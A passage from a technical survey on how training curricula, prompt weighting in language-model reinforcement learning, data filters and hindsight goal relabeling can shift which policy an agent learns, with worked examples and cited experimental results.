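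For this argument to carry over to a trained agent, four conditions have to hold:

- the curriculum includes every level that occurs in deployment, which is called shared support;
- the agent can infer, at no cost, any hidden fact that affects what it should do;
- the policy has enough capacity to behave differently on different levels;
- training actually reaches the best policy.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the best policy to stay the same. For example, driving fast is still the best policy when the share of hidden ice rises from 5 to 6 percent.

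Shared support fails if the curriculum leaves out icy roads. Their factor is then zero, and the training objective is the same whatever the car would do on ice. Even if the car can see ice, a car that speeds up when it sees it ties for best in training. A curriculum can also drop levels without anyone intending it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look the same to the agent but require different turns. The reward is 1 for the right turn and -1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its regret, the gap between its expected return and the best possible return, is 1. The reward for solving an ordinary maze is 0.9, so the agent's regret there is never more than 0.9. A curriculum that always picks the levels with the highest regret will end up alternating between the two T-mazes and never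 show the agent an ordinary maze, although ordinary mazes are the only levels where it can still improve.

The condition on hidden facts can fail even when the agent has a useful clue. Suppose a warning light comes on for 80 percent of icy roads and 10 percent of dry ones. When the light is off in deployment, the chance of ice is about 1 percent and the car should drive fast. When the light is off under the curriculum, the chance of ice is 18 percent, so the car learns to drive slowly. If the light missed only 5 percent of icy roads, the best policy would be the same under the curriculum as in deployment. The clue can be imperfect as long as the curriculum cannot push the odds of ice past 1 in 15.

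In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in learning from recordings of an expert. The recordings omit a variable that the expert could see, and its values occur with different frequencies in the recordings than in actual use. If the variable doesn't affect how the environment responds to actions, it may be impossible to tell from the recordings whether a policy is the best or the worst possible. If it doesn't affect the reward, and the recordings cover every value it can take, any policy that reproduces the recorded behavior is optimal.

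Capacity fails if the car can see the ice but has only one speed setting for all roads. It then faces the same choice as a car that cannot see the ice, with the same threshold of 1 in 15. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. The line cannot match the whole curve, and the weights on the data points determine which parts it gets wrong.

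Large neural networks can often fit all their training data, so they face no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs while making one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. This weighting affected the answers early on, but the effect mostly disappeared after enough training. With nine runs pooled for each weighting, 82 percent of the differently weighted networks agreed on an average test picture, compared with 78 percent of networks that differed only in their random starting values. Penalizing large parameter values brought some of the effect back.

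This evidence is reassuring about visible ice, though it comes from labeling pictures rather than choosing actions. It doesn't help with hidden ice, because the car's observations are the same before a good trip and before a crash. No network, however large, can get both right, so how often each occurs still matters.

Finally, training may stop short of the best policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studied a control problem in which the agent cannot observe everything. The best policy available to the agent performed only 10.4 percent worse than an ideal controller with full information, but a standard learning algorithm settled on a policy 35 percent worse than that best policy because its value estimates were biased. A curriculum can therefore leave the best policy unchanged and still influence which inferior policy the agent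 learns. If visible ice occurs on 1 training road in 10,000, the best policy still slows down for it, but a car that never slows loses less than 0.006 per trip on average, so training may well end before the car learns to slow down.

Many ordinary curricula meet the first two conditions. A robot that starts closer to the door can usually tell where it is, so Florensa and colleagues could move the starting points as long as the original and new sets covered the same states. Jiang and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in curricula over goals, because the agent can see its goal.

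### Correcting the odds during training

Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch between $P$ and $Q$ *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. They worked out when it does harm. Let $\theta$ stand for the hidden settings of a level and $\tau$ for everything the agent has seen and done so far. The value of continuing with policy $\pi$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\Pr(\tau \mid \theta)\,V(\pi \mid \tau,\theta),$$

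where $V(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$ is the value of $\pi$ if the hidden settings are $\theta$. The curriculum changes only $P(\theta)$. If the history rules out all settings but one, a single term remains, and changing $P(\theta)$ has no effect on which policy has the highest value. If several settings remain possible, the curriculum changes the odds on which the agent bases its decision.

One remedy, which Jiang and colleagues call *naive grounding*, is to draw the hidden facts from their true distribution and let the curriculum set everything else. The car can practice on difficult bends as often as the curriculum requires, but only 5 percent of its roads have ice, so it loses the extra practice on ice.

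Another remedy is to reverse the factors and multiply each return by $Q(x)/P(x)$. With half of the training roads icy, returns on ice would be multiplied by 0.1 and returns on dry road by 1.9. The averages come out right, but the individual returns become noisier. A slow trip always earns 6, but training would record 0.6 on ice and 11.4 on dry road. If dry roads made up only 1 percent of practice, each dry return would be multiplied by 95. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that weighted estimates usually have a higher variance, and that flattening the weights to reduce it brings back some bias.

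Jiang and colleagues propose a method called SAMPLR (Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay), which keeps the extra practice on ice but changes what the agent learns from it. In their driving experiment it works as follows:

1. The program picks a track from a store of tracks on which the car seems to have the most left to learn. The track may be much icier than usual.
2. The car drives on it, and the program counts the icy and dry tiles it has crossed.
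3. From these counts, the program calculates how much ice to expect ahead on a real track with the same history.
4. It copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the ice on all the tiles ahead according to that estimate.
5. It carries out the car's next action in the second simulator and records the reward and the next state.
6. It trains the policy on these substitute outcomes, while the car continues on the original track.

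In the experiment, a track's ice rate followed a distribution with an average of 1 in 16. If four of the first ten tiles are icy, the estimated rate for the rest of the track rises to 5 in 26, or about 19 percent.

In the simpler example with one choice of speed, the curriculum may send the car down an icy road half the time. But when the car chooses its speed, it has no evidence of ice yet, so only 5 percent of the substitute outcomes are icy, and driving fast earns 7.0 on average in the data the policy learns from. Once the car is sliding, its history contains evidence of ice, so the substitute outcomes are icy too, and the car learns to handle a skid from the extra practice.

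Jiang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best on the substitute outcomes is also best under the true distribution, for every history that occurs in training. If the curriculum keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, the policy is also close to the best on each level, including the rare ones. Both results assume that the learning algorithm finds a policy at least close to the best, so they guarantee that the objective is faithful to the task, but not that the trained policy will be.

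SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can be reset to any state, and information on how common the hidden facts are in deployment. Most simulators meet the first requirement or can easily be adapted. For the second, Jiang and colleagues suggest using past data or, in games of chance, the rules of the game. But if the designer wrongly believes that 50 percent of real roads are icy, SAMPLR will train the car for that proportion of icy roads.

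### What the experiments found

In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent had to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit was correct on each level, and the agent could not tell which. The apple was correct on 70 percent of levels and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct on 30 percent and gave a reward of 10. Always choosing the apple therefore gave an average reward of 2.1, and always choosing the banana gave 3.0.

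With randomly drawn levels, the agent had trouble getting through the rooms and leveled off at about 1.0. The plain curriculum, which also controlled which fruit was correct, did even worse. It kept switching between levels that favored the apple and levels that favored the banana, so the agent never settled on either. With naive grounding, the curriculum chose the rooms but the apple stayed correct on 70 percent of levels. This agent solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana whenever it reached the last room. (SAMPLR and naive grounding are the same method here, because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.)

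The two choices earn the same when the apple is correct on 10 of every 13 levels, or 77 percent, so at 70 percent a small shift in the training distribution is enough to change which choice is best. The harm was smaller in tests where the frequency was farther from the break-even point.

The driving experiment used patches of invisible ice on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. Jiang and colleagues trained the cars for 5 million steps, then tested them on longer and more complex tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives the average return over ten training runs.

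| Ice on the test tracks | Random tracks | Plain curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

The clearest evidence of harm comes from comparing the plain curriculum with naive grounding, because they differ mainly in whether the curriculum controls the ice. Under the true distribution, the plain curriculum scored 543 (standard error 21) and naive grounding scored 618 (standard error 6). SAMPLR did no better than naive grounding there, but it did much better on tracks with 40 or 60 percent ice. These figures show what SAMPLR's correction can do under ideal conditions, since the program had a perfect second simulator and calculated the odds of ice exactly.

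The plain curriculum included less ice than random sampling did, and it did not produce the overcautious driver of the original example. Jiang and colleagues suggest that dry tracks allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret, so a curriculum that selects for high regret favors them. A designer who expected the curriculum to favor difficult roads would have been wrong about the direction of the bias.

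### Ending on the deployment distribution

Many curricula end with the deployment distribution, as the hunting world of Co-Reyes and colleagues did when the docile deer ran out. In that last stage, $P$ equals $Q$ and every factor is 1, so the objective is again the intended one. Similarly, prioritized experience replay, which Fujimoto and colleagues studied, draws steps with large errors more often but gradually increases its correction for this from partial to full.

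The right objective in the last stage does not guarantee the right policy. Suppose the car finishes the earlier stages always driving slowly. With ice on 5 percent of trips, driving fast would now earn 1 more per trip on average, but the car can only learn this by trying it. If it has stopped exploring, it will keep driving slowly and earning 6. If it does explore, each fast trip earns either 10 or −50, so it takes roughly 700 fast trips, about 35 of them on ice, before an average advantage of 1 is twice as large as its standard error. A short final stage may not provide enough trips to correct the policy, and it may also fail to remove a wrong goal learned in an earlier stage.

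The order of the stages matters as well. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a task with two decisions in which the agent can see a fact when making the first decision but not the second. The fact holds 10 percent of the time in the intended task and 90 percent of the time in the first training stage. The agent learns the right rule for the first decision, because it can see the fact, but the wrong rule for the second. Another stage, which changes the dynamics, corrects the second rule but overwrites the first. The agent's expected reward on the intended task falls from 0.55 to 0.50, while the best policy would earn 0.95. Alternating between the two stages doesn't help, because each undoes what the agent learned in the other.

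Li and colleagues proved that a curriculum avoids this problem if each stage is safe for every decision that earlier stages were safe for. The proof assumes that the agent's current observations contain everything it needs from the past. A curriculum that works backward from the goal can meet this requirement, since each new stage adds earlier decisions and keeps the later ones. This gives some theoretical support to reverse curricula like the one Florensa and colleagues built.

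### Levels that never occur in deployment

A curriculum that selects levels can teach a different policy from one that alters them, even when the resulting levels look the same. In a box-pushing game that Li and colleagues adapted, a hidden variable determines both the color of the box and the reward for pushing it to the goal. A quarter of the time the box is yellow and pushing it earns 10. The rest of the time it is blue and pushing it loses 10. If the curriculum selects levels where the hidden variable makes the box yellow, pushing earns 10. If it colors every box yellow instead, the reward still depends on the hidden variable, so pushing earns $\tfrac14 \times 10 - \tfrac34 \times 10 = -5$ on average and the agent learns never to push a box.

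Four existing curriculum methods failed to teach this game when they could set the color. Once Li and colleagues prevented them from setting it, all four succeeded and did better than training on the intended task from the start. The experiments used small simulated worlds with five runs each. Their method also needs a correct diagram of which variables influence which, so the designer must understand the environment well enough to know what is safe to change.

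Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, offer a guarantee for altered dynamics, but it requires even more knowledge. The designer starts with a simplified policy that is already known to be nearly optimal in the original environment. The method then alters the dynamics, the reward or both, so that this policy becomes the only best one, by a margin $\delta$ over any other action. If an agent comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return in the altered environment, its shortfall in the original one is at most

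$$\epsilon_V + \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\delta},$$

where $\epsilon_V$ is the shortfall of the designer's own policy, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.2. The altered environment is safe because the designer already knew roughly what the agent should do.

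Software that generates new levels can run into the same problem. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained agents to find a goal on a grid while seeing only the neighboring tiles. On the intended levels, moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Methods that generated levels without regard to this pattern made moss a poor clue, and their agents did badly on the intended levels. Garcin and colleagues instead trained a model on 512 sample levels and used it to generate similar ones. On new levels of the intended kind, their agents earned 1.2 times as much reward as agents trained with the next best method. Unlike SAMPLR, this approach does not require the full deployment distribution, but the sample levels have to represent it.

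They also found that reweighting levels can do harm by itself. In Miner, a simulated game, one curriculum favored levels on which the agent's value estimates were far off. The agent scored as well on the curriculum's mix of levels as an agent trained on an even mix did on the even mix. But it scored lower on the even mix, and adding training levels did not improve its test scores.

Recent work on automatic curricula often aims for more than a high average in deployment. *PACE* (2026) describes the field as training agents that generalize across a family of environments, and *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks a policy that performs well across the whole set. If one policy is best on every level, it meets this broader aim and also has the highest average in deployment. When ice is hidden, no policy is best on every road, so someone has to decide how much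 each road counts. For example, minimizing the car's largest expected regret on any road would make it drive slowly on 14 of every 15 trips, however rare ice is.

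## Choosing and weighting prompts in language-model training

Designers face the same decision when they train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model reads a prompt, such as a math problem, and writes an answer. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Designers often leave this rule alone and change what the model practices on. They drop some prompts, put others in order, or let some affect the model more than others. (Some systems also let the model write its own prompts, but here the prompts come from a fixed collection.)

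### What common algorithms maximize

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the model solves prompt $x$ in one attempt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that several popular training algorithms maximize the average of $h(p)$ over the prompts, where $h$ is an increasing function that differs from one algorithm to another. To raise this average, training changes the model's parameters in the direction

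$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h'(p(x))\,\nabla p(x)\,\big].$$

Here $\nabla p(x)$ is the change that most quickly raises the chance of solving prompt $x$, and the slope $h'(p(x))$ is the prompt's weight.

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, has $h(p) = p$. It gives every prompt a weight of 1, so it maximizes the average success rate. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the expected direction of the update. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the division gives each prompt a weight of about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the slope of $h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

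Rejection sampling trains only on the correct answers, averaged for each prompt, and its $h$ is close to $\log p$. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another objective, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The table gives the weights for prompts that the model solves 1, 50 and 99 percent of the time.

| Objective | $h(p)$ | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
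|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Pass@8 | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the designer sets the overall size of the updates separately. Under GRPO, a prompt with a success rate of 1 percent or 99 percent has about five times the weight of a prompt at 50 percent. Raising the success rate from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts about as much as raising it from 50 to 55 percent.

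The factor of five assumes very large groups. With 16 answers per prompt, a prompt that the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time produces no correct answer in 85 percent of groups. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it gives GRPO no training signal. For groups of 16, Davis and Recht's formula gives a factor of about 1.9.

GRPO gives hard prompts more weight per unit of improvement in the success rate $p$, but Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write that it plays down hard prompts. They are measuring the whole gradient, which is small when correct answers are rare because $\nabla p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Other things equal, REINFORCE's gradient is about 25 times smaller at a 1 percent success rate than at 50 percent, and GRPO's is about 5 times smaller.

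Weighting prompts has the same effect as drawing them from a different distribution, as with a curriculum over levels. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats filters, curricula and weights as ways of controlling that distribution. Unlike a fixed curriculum, GRPO uses weights that depend on the model's current success rates, so the effective distribution shifts as the model learns.

### When the weights change which model is best

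If one model can solve every prompt every time, then $p = 1$ everywhere and every increasing $h$ reaches its maximum. Davis and Recht conclude that all these objectives then share an optimum, although the choice of $h$ may still affect how training reaches it. The same was true of the car that could see the ice, because one policy was best on every road.

If no available model can solve every prompt, the weights can determine which prompts the trained model does well on. Suppose half the prompts are algebra problems and half are geometry problems, and training can produce either of two models. Model A solves each algebra problem 80 percent of the time and each geometry problem 1 percent of the time, while model B's rates are 60 and 15 percent. A is better by REINFORCE's objective, the average success rate, which is 40.5 percent for A and 37.5 percent for B. But B is better by GRPO's objective,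 which is 1.28 for B and 1.21 for A.

Which objective is faithful depends on how people will use the model. For someone who takes the first answer, A is right more often. If a program can check eight attempts and pick out a correct one, pass@8 is the right objective, and B succeeds on 86 percent of prompts compared with 54 percent for A. Sun and colleagues argue that no weighting is best for every purpose, because the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk.

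Barakat and colleagues studied how this kind of competition arises. On any single prompt, pass@k and the success rate rise and fall together. The two objectives can conflict across prompts because all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps one can hurt another. Suppose the model solves each of nine easy prompts 90 percent of the time and one hard prompt 10 percent of the time, and an update would lower the success rate on each easy prompt by 1 percentage point and raise it on the hard one by 2. The average success rate would fall by 0.7 points, so REINFORCE would move the model the other way. Pass@8 gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.8 and each easy one a weight of less than a millionth, so training on pass@8 would make the update.

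To test this, Barakat and colleagues trained a math model with 1.5 billion parameters on pass@8, in five separate runs. On 500 new problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, while single-attempt success fell from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The parameter updates that would improve the two measures also became more opposed during training. The runs adjusted only about 2.6 million added parameters, so the prompts may have competed more than if the whole model had been trained. The drop still matters in practice. Barakat and colleagues point out that many users need the first answer to be right, because extra attempts take time and money and a reliable checker may not exist.

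### Giving failing prompts more weight

Giving extra weight to prompts that a model often fails doesn't always lower its single-attempt accuracy. Heckel and colleagues tested several rules that do this, including one with a weight of $1/p$, on a 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved about 2.5 percent of a set of arithmetic puzzles. The model reached about 80 percent under these rules and about 74 percent under GRPO.

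RLOO, a REINFORCE variant that also weights all prompts equally, stopped near 74 percent too. Its objective is the average success rate, which is exactly what the test measured, yet it produced a worse model than rules with a different, less faithful objective.

Heckel and colleagues suggest that GRPO and RLOO stalled because the prompts that still failed late in training had too little influence. Part of the difference came from groups in which every answer was wrong. GRPO ignores these groups, while the new rules make each wrong answer less likely. Removing this feature from one of the rules made training less stable and lowered performance.

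The advantage did not carry over to models that could already reason fairly well. One such model started at 38 percent on competition math and reached 53 to 56 percent under every rule. The algorithm's details can also matter more than its objective. A weight of $1/p$ corresponds to the objective $h(p) = \log p$, which rejection sampling also roughly optimizes, but Heckel and colleagues found rejection sampling less competitive.

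Sun and colleagues propose CurveRL, which weights a prompt by how its success rate compares with those of other recent prompts. It gives more weight to prompts whose success rates rank low and to prompts whose success rates are common. They compared it with GRPO and with MaxRL, whose weight is approximately $1/p$. The table shows average success on five math benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

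| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 26.7% | 53.4% |

Weighting hard prompts more heavily improved both measures here, whereas pass@8 training improved one at the expense of the other. One likely reason is that the two rules give different weight to prompts the model already solves. With a weight of $1/p$, a prompt solved 99 percent of the time counts about as much as it does under REINFORCE. Under pass@8 it counts for almost nothing, so training can make the model worse at that prompt with little effect on the objective. The score of the model in Barakat and colleagues' experiment could also fall further, since it started at 70 percent, while Heckel and colleagues' puzzle solver started at 2.5 percent.

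### Filters and schedules

Filtering out a prompt gives it a weight of zero. Sun and colleagues describe a common filter that discards a prompt when the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. With eight answers per prompt, it discards a prompt that the model answers correctly 1 percent of the time in about 92 percent of cases, and one that the model answers correctly half the time in less than 1 percent of cases. Under GRPO, the discarded groups would have had no effect on the update's direction, so dropping them changes only the average update's size, and the same prompts can return in a later round. If the designer applies the filter only once, before training, it permanently removes the discarded prompts from the objective, just as a curriculum might leave out icy roads.

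Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, write a curriculum as a set of weights that change over time. At stage $t$, the program keeps a fraction $\beta_t$ of the prompts, choosing those on which the model is least uncertain about each next word. Each of these gets a weight of $1/\beta_t$, and the others get 0. The fraction rises to 1 as training goes on. If $L$ is the objective on all prompts and $L_t$ the objective at stage $t$, then

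$$|L - L_t| \le 2L_{\max}(1-\beta_t),$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the objective can take on a single prompt. The bound holds because $L$ is a weighted average of the kept and the dropped prompts, so removing the dropped ones shifts it by $(1-\beta_t)$ times the difference between the two groups.

With 20 percent of the prompts kept, the gap can be as large as $1.6L_{\max}$, so the bound is only a weak constraint in early stages. The bound reaches zero only when every prompt has been restored, and even then it doesn't show that the last stage corrects what the model learned earlier.

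Cai and Sugiyama designed their method mainly to keep training stable when no reliable checker exists, and they report that it beat the alternatives both with and without a reliable checker. In their tests, two earlier curricula did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter math model trained with checked answers. The model averaged 31.6 percent on six benchmarks without a curriculum and 31.1 and 31.0 percent with the two curricula, differences small enough to be noise.

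### Order and coverage

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled all of a model's training data in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* to separate the effects of order and coverage. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on invented stories about family relations and objects that change hands. The problems had 10 levels of depth (the number of reasoning steps) and 6 levels of complexity (the amount of distracting material), for 60 combinations. The model first learned the eight easiest combinations by predicting text. It then trained with GRPO on 220,000 tasks, and the researchers varied which combinations the tasks came from and the order of the tasks. An answer passed only if its reasoning steps were also correct.

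Zhu and colleagues also compared different orderings of the same set of problems. Mixing all the difficulties throughout training beat a three-stage easy-to-hard curriculum by 3.7 percentage points when the stages increased in complexity, and by 6.1 points when they increased in depth. It beat the reverse order by 2.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. Each curriculum left the model better at the difficulty it trained on last, which they explain by the lack of later updates to overwrite that learning. They conclude that order "cannot substitute for coverage".

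The researchers' curricula ended with only the hardest or only the easiest problems, so the experiment doesn't test curricula that return to the full, intended mix at the end. When they mixed 20 percent of earlier problems into the later stages, the model kept more of its skill on easy problems, but the effect on hard ones was small and inconsistent.

In another comparison, a model trained on both deeper problems and more complex ones scored 5.5 points higher than one trained on a set that extended only complexity, and 7.2 points higher than one trained on a set that extended only depth. Omitting easy problems could also do harm. One training set left out only the eight combinations that the model had learned first. Some of the omitted problems required the model to work out a missing event or fact, and the share of these that it could solve within 128 attempts was 18 points lower after GRPO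 on this set than before. A filter that permanently removes problems the model already solves could cause the same kind of loss.

Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of a few points may not be reliable. They also compared orderings only on the 107-million-parameter model.

Mixed training may do well partly because it produces an easy-to-hard order without a schedule. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved that this order emerges in a simplified language model that has to carry out a chain of steps. The model learns short chains first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable. Progress is steady if the chain lengths are close together, but large gaps between them cause long periods with no improvement. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.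 Removing problems of medium difficulty can therefore delay learning on the hard ones, even if every hard problem stays in the training set.

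## When relabeled goals change what is learned

Goal relabeling sets the goal after the model's attempt, when the outcome is already known, whereas a filter or schedule selects the problem beforehand. Relabeling can therefore make actions that reached an outcome by luck seem like a reliable way to reach it.

### How hindsight experience replay works

Andrychowicz and colleagues named their version of relabeling *hindsight experience replay*. It uses the value estimates of Q-learning but makes them depend on the goal $g$ as well, written $Q(s,a,g)$. When the parcel robot has set out for number 12 and ended up at the bakery, the method works as follows:

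1. The program stores every step of the trip: the state, the action, the next state $s'$, the goal and the reward, which is 0 throughout.
2. It picks a goal that the robot did reach, such as the bakery, and stores every step again with the bakery in place of number 12.
3. It recomputes the reward for each copied step by the same rule as before, so the step that reaches the bakery now earns 1.
4. It draws steps from the store, originals and copies alike, and moves each estimate $Q(s,a,g)$ toward $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)$.

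In one test by Andrychowicz and colleagues, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. It managed strings of up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. A simulated robot arm learned to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target with relabeling, but learned none of these tasks without it. When the reward was based on the object's distance from the target, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without relabeling, and sometimes learned not to touch the box. But these distance rewards replaced the reward for success instead of adding to it, so the result is not evidence against potential-based bonuses.

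The best results came from adding four or eight copies of each step, each relabeled with a goal that the arm reached later in the same attempt. With four copies, relabeled steps make up 80 percent of the data. With more than eight, performance fell because steps with the original goals made up too little of the data.

The reward rule in step 3 is the same for every goal. Relabeling changes how often the robot practices each goal, but this need not change which policy is best, because the robot can see its goal. The more serious change is that a relabeled goal contains information about random events during the trip, because it comes from the outcome. On an ordinary trip, the program fixes the goal before the robot moves, so the goal contains no such information.

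### When luck looks like skill

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved two theorems about when this matters. The first covers deterministic environments, where the state and action together determine the next state. If the agent can reach every state from every other and sometimes tries each action, hindsight experience replay is unbiased, meaning its average update moves the estimates toward the same targets as ordinary Q-learning. This holds because, once the state and action are known, knowing the goal adds no information about the next state. Many simulated robots are deterministic, which helps explain why the method works so well on them.

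For the second theorem, Blier and Ollivier take any environment with finitely many states and add one action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They prove that hindsight experience replay then overestimates the value of this action for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move.

Suppose the parcel robot's estate has ten places, and a chute drops the robot at one of them at random, where it stays stuck. The chute takes the robot to any given goal 10 percent of the time. But if the program relabels the data by changing each trip's goal to the place where the robot landed, the chute leads to the goal 100 percent of the time in the relabeled data.

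The original trips stay in the store and correct this only in part. If the robot uses the chute equally often for every goal, and 80 percent of the data is relabeled, the chute seems to work with probability

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering by a reliable three-step walk is worth 0.81. The robot therefore prefers the chute, even though the chute's true value is 0.1.

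More data would not help, because the estimates converge to the wrong value. The robot has in effect trained in an environment where the chute takes it to whatever goal it has, and no such chute exists in deployment. The reward was correct for every stored step, but relabeling changed what actions appeared to lead to, not just how often the robot practiced each goal.

Blier and Ollivier found the same failure in an experiment. When a simulated agent could use the random jump, hindsight experience replay did not learn the task, while Q-learning without relabeling did. Randomness alone did not cause the failure. Every ordinary move also included some random noise, yet without the jump, relabeling learned fastest. The noise was the same for every action, so it probably did little to change their ranking. The bias is most dangerous when the agent can choose between a reliable action and one with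 a very uncertain outcome.

### Corrections and what they cost

Blier and Ollivier's correction updates the estimates for two goals at each step. The program first raises the estimate for the place the robot has reached. It then draws a second goal at random, independently of the outcome, and moves that goal's estimate toward the discounted value of the next state. The chute therefore gets credit for reaching a place only in proportion to how often it leads there. The updates are unbiased but noisier. The corrected method learned despite the random jump, but it failed at a simulated pushing task that ordinary hindsight experience replay solves easily.

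*USHER* (2022) keeps the relabeled goals and reweights the data to cancel the bias. This raised success rates in a range of random environments, but the paper leaves the effect of limited data to future work.

An earlier method, *ARCHER* (2018), gives relabeled steps more aggressive rewards than original ones. It therefore changes the reward to fix relabeling, which designers often choose so that they can leave the reward alone. *ARCHER* also attributes the bias to a different cause, the assumption that the robot would have taken the same action if the bakery had been its goal from the start. Blier and Ollivier's first theorem implies that this mismatch causes no bias in a deterministic environment, because Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy would not take.

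A designer can also use every step to update the estimates for every goal, including those the agent missed, instead of choosing goals by outcome. Luck then no longer affects which goals are updated, although Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, recommend the method mainly because it extracts more information from each step. Their network outputs values for all goals at once. With 512 goals, training was only 34 percent slower than with one goal per step, while copying every step 512 times was 264 times slower than their method. The basic network did worse on some easy goals, which they fixed by using it to teach a second network that takes one goal as input. The method needs a finite list of goals and a reward rule for each.

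### Imitating relabeled attempts

Some methods relabel each attempt with an outcome it reached and train the policy to copy the actions taken in that attempt, without estimating values. This is simpler, but it can fail even where hindsight experience replay is unbiased.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that such imitation amounts to two steps. Let $\beta(a \mid s, g)$ be the old policy for goal $g$. The first step averages the old policies for all goals into one policy $\bar\beta(a \mid s)$, weighted by how often the agent was pursuing each goal in that state. The second step favors actions that tend to lead to the goal in question:

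$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \;\propto\; \bar\beta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a,g).$$

The second step improves the policy, but the first can make it worse by mixing in actions the agent took for other purposes.

For example, suppose the robot starts at a fork. The left lane reaches the bakery in one step. The right lane passes number 12 and reaches the bakery in five. At first the robot always chooses correctly, going left for the bakery and right for number 12, and after delivering at number 12 it returns past the bakery. The program relabels those return trips as trips to the bakery. If the robot has each goal equally often, the averaged policy goes left half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bakery is worth 1 by the left lane and $0.9^4 = 0.66$ by the right. The new policy for the bakery therefore goes left with probability

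$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.66} = 0.60.$$

The robot used to take the short route every time and now takes it 60 percent of the time. If it collects new trips and repeats the process, the figure falls to 40 percent, then to 27, and then toward zero. Nothing in this example is random. A robot trained with Q-learning on the same relabeled trips would compare 1 with 0.66 and always go left.

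In the example Eysenbach and colleagues constructed, one round of imitation lowered the reward by about 13 percent. They also proved that repeated rounds can keep making a policy worse, and that larger datasets or networks don't solve the problem. The harm is most likely when different goals take the agent through the same states but require different actions there. If the goals call for similar actions, averaging across goals can help because it pools more data.

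They also present a simple modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions. By the formula, such a change has to make $Q$ adjust the old policy for the same goal instead of the average over all goals. Dividing the imitated policy by $\bar\beta$ leaves only $Q$, which can then be used this way. The robot would then keep going left at the fork when its goal is the bakery.

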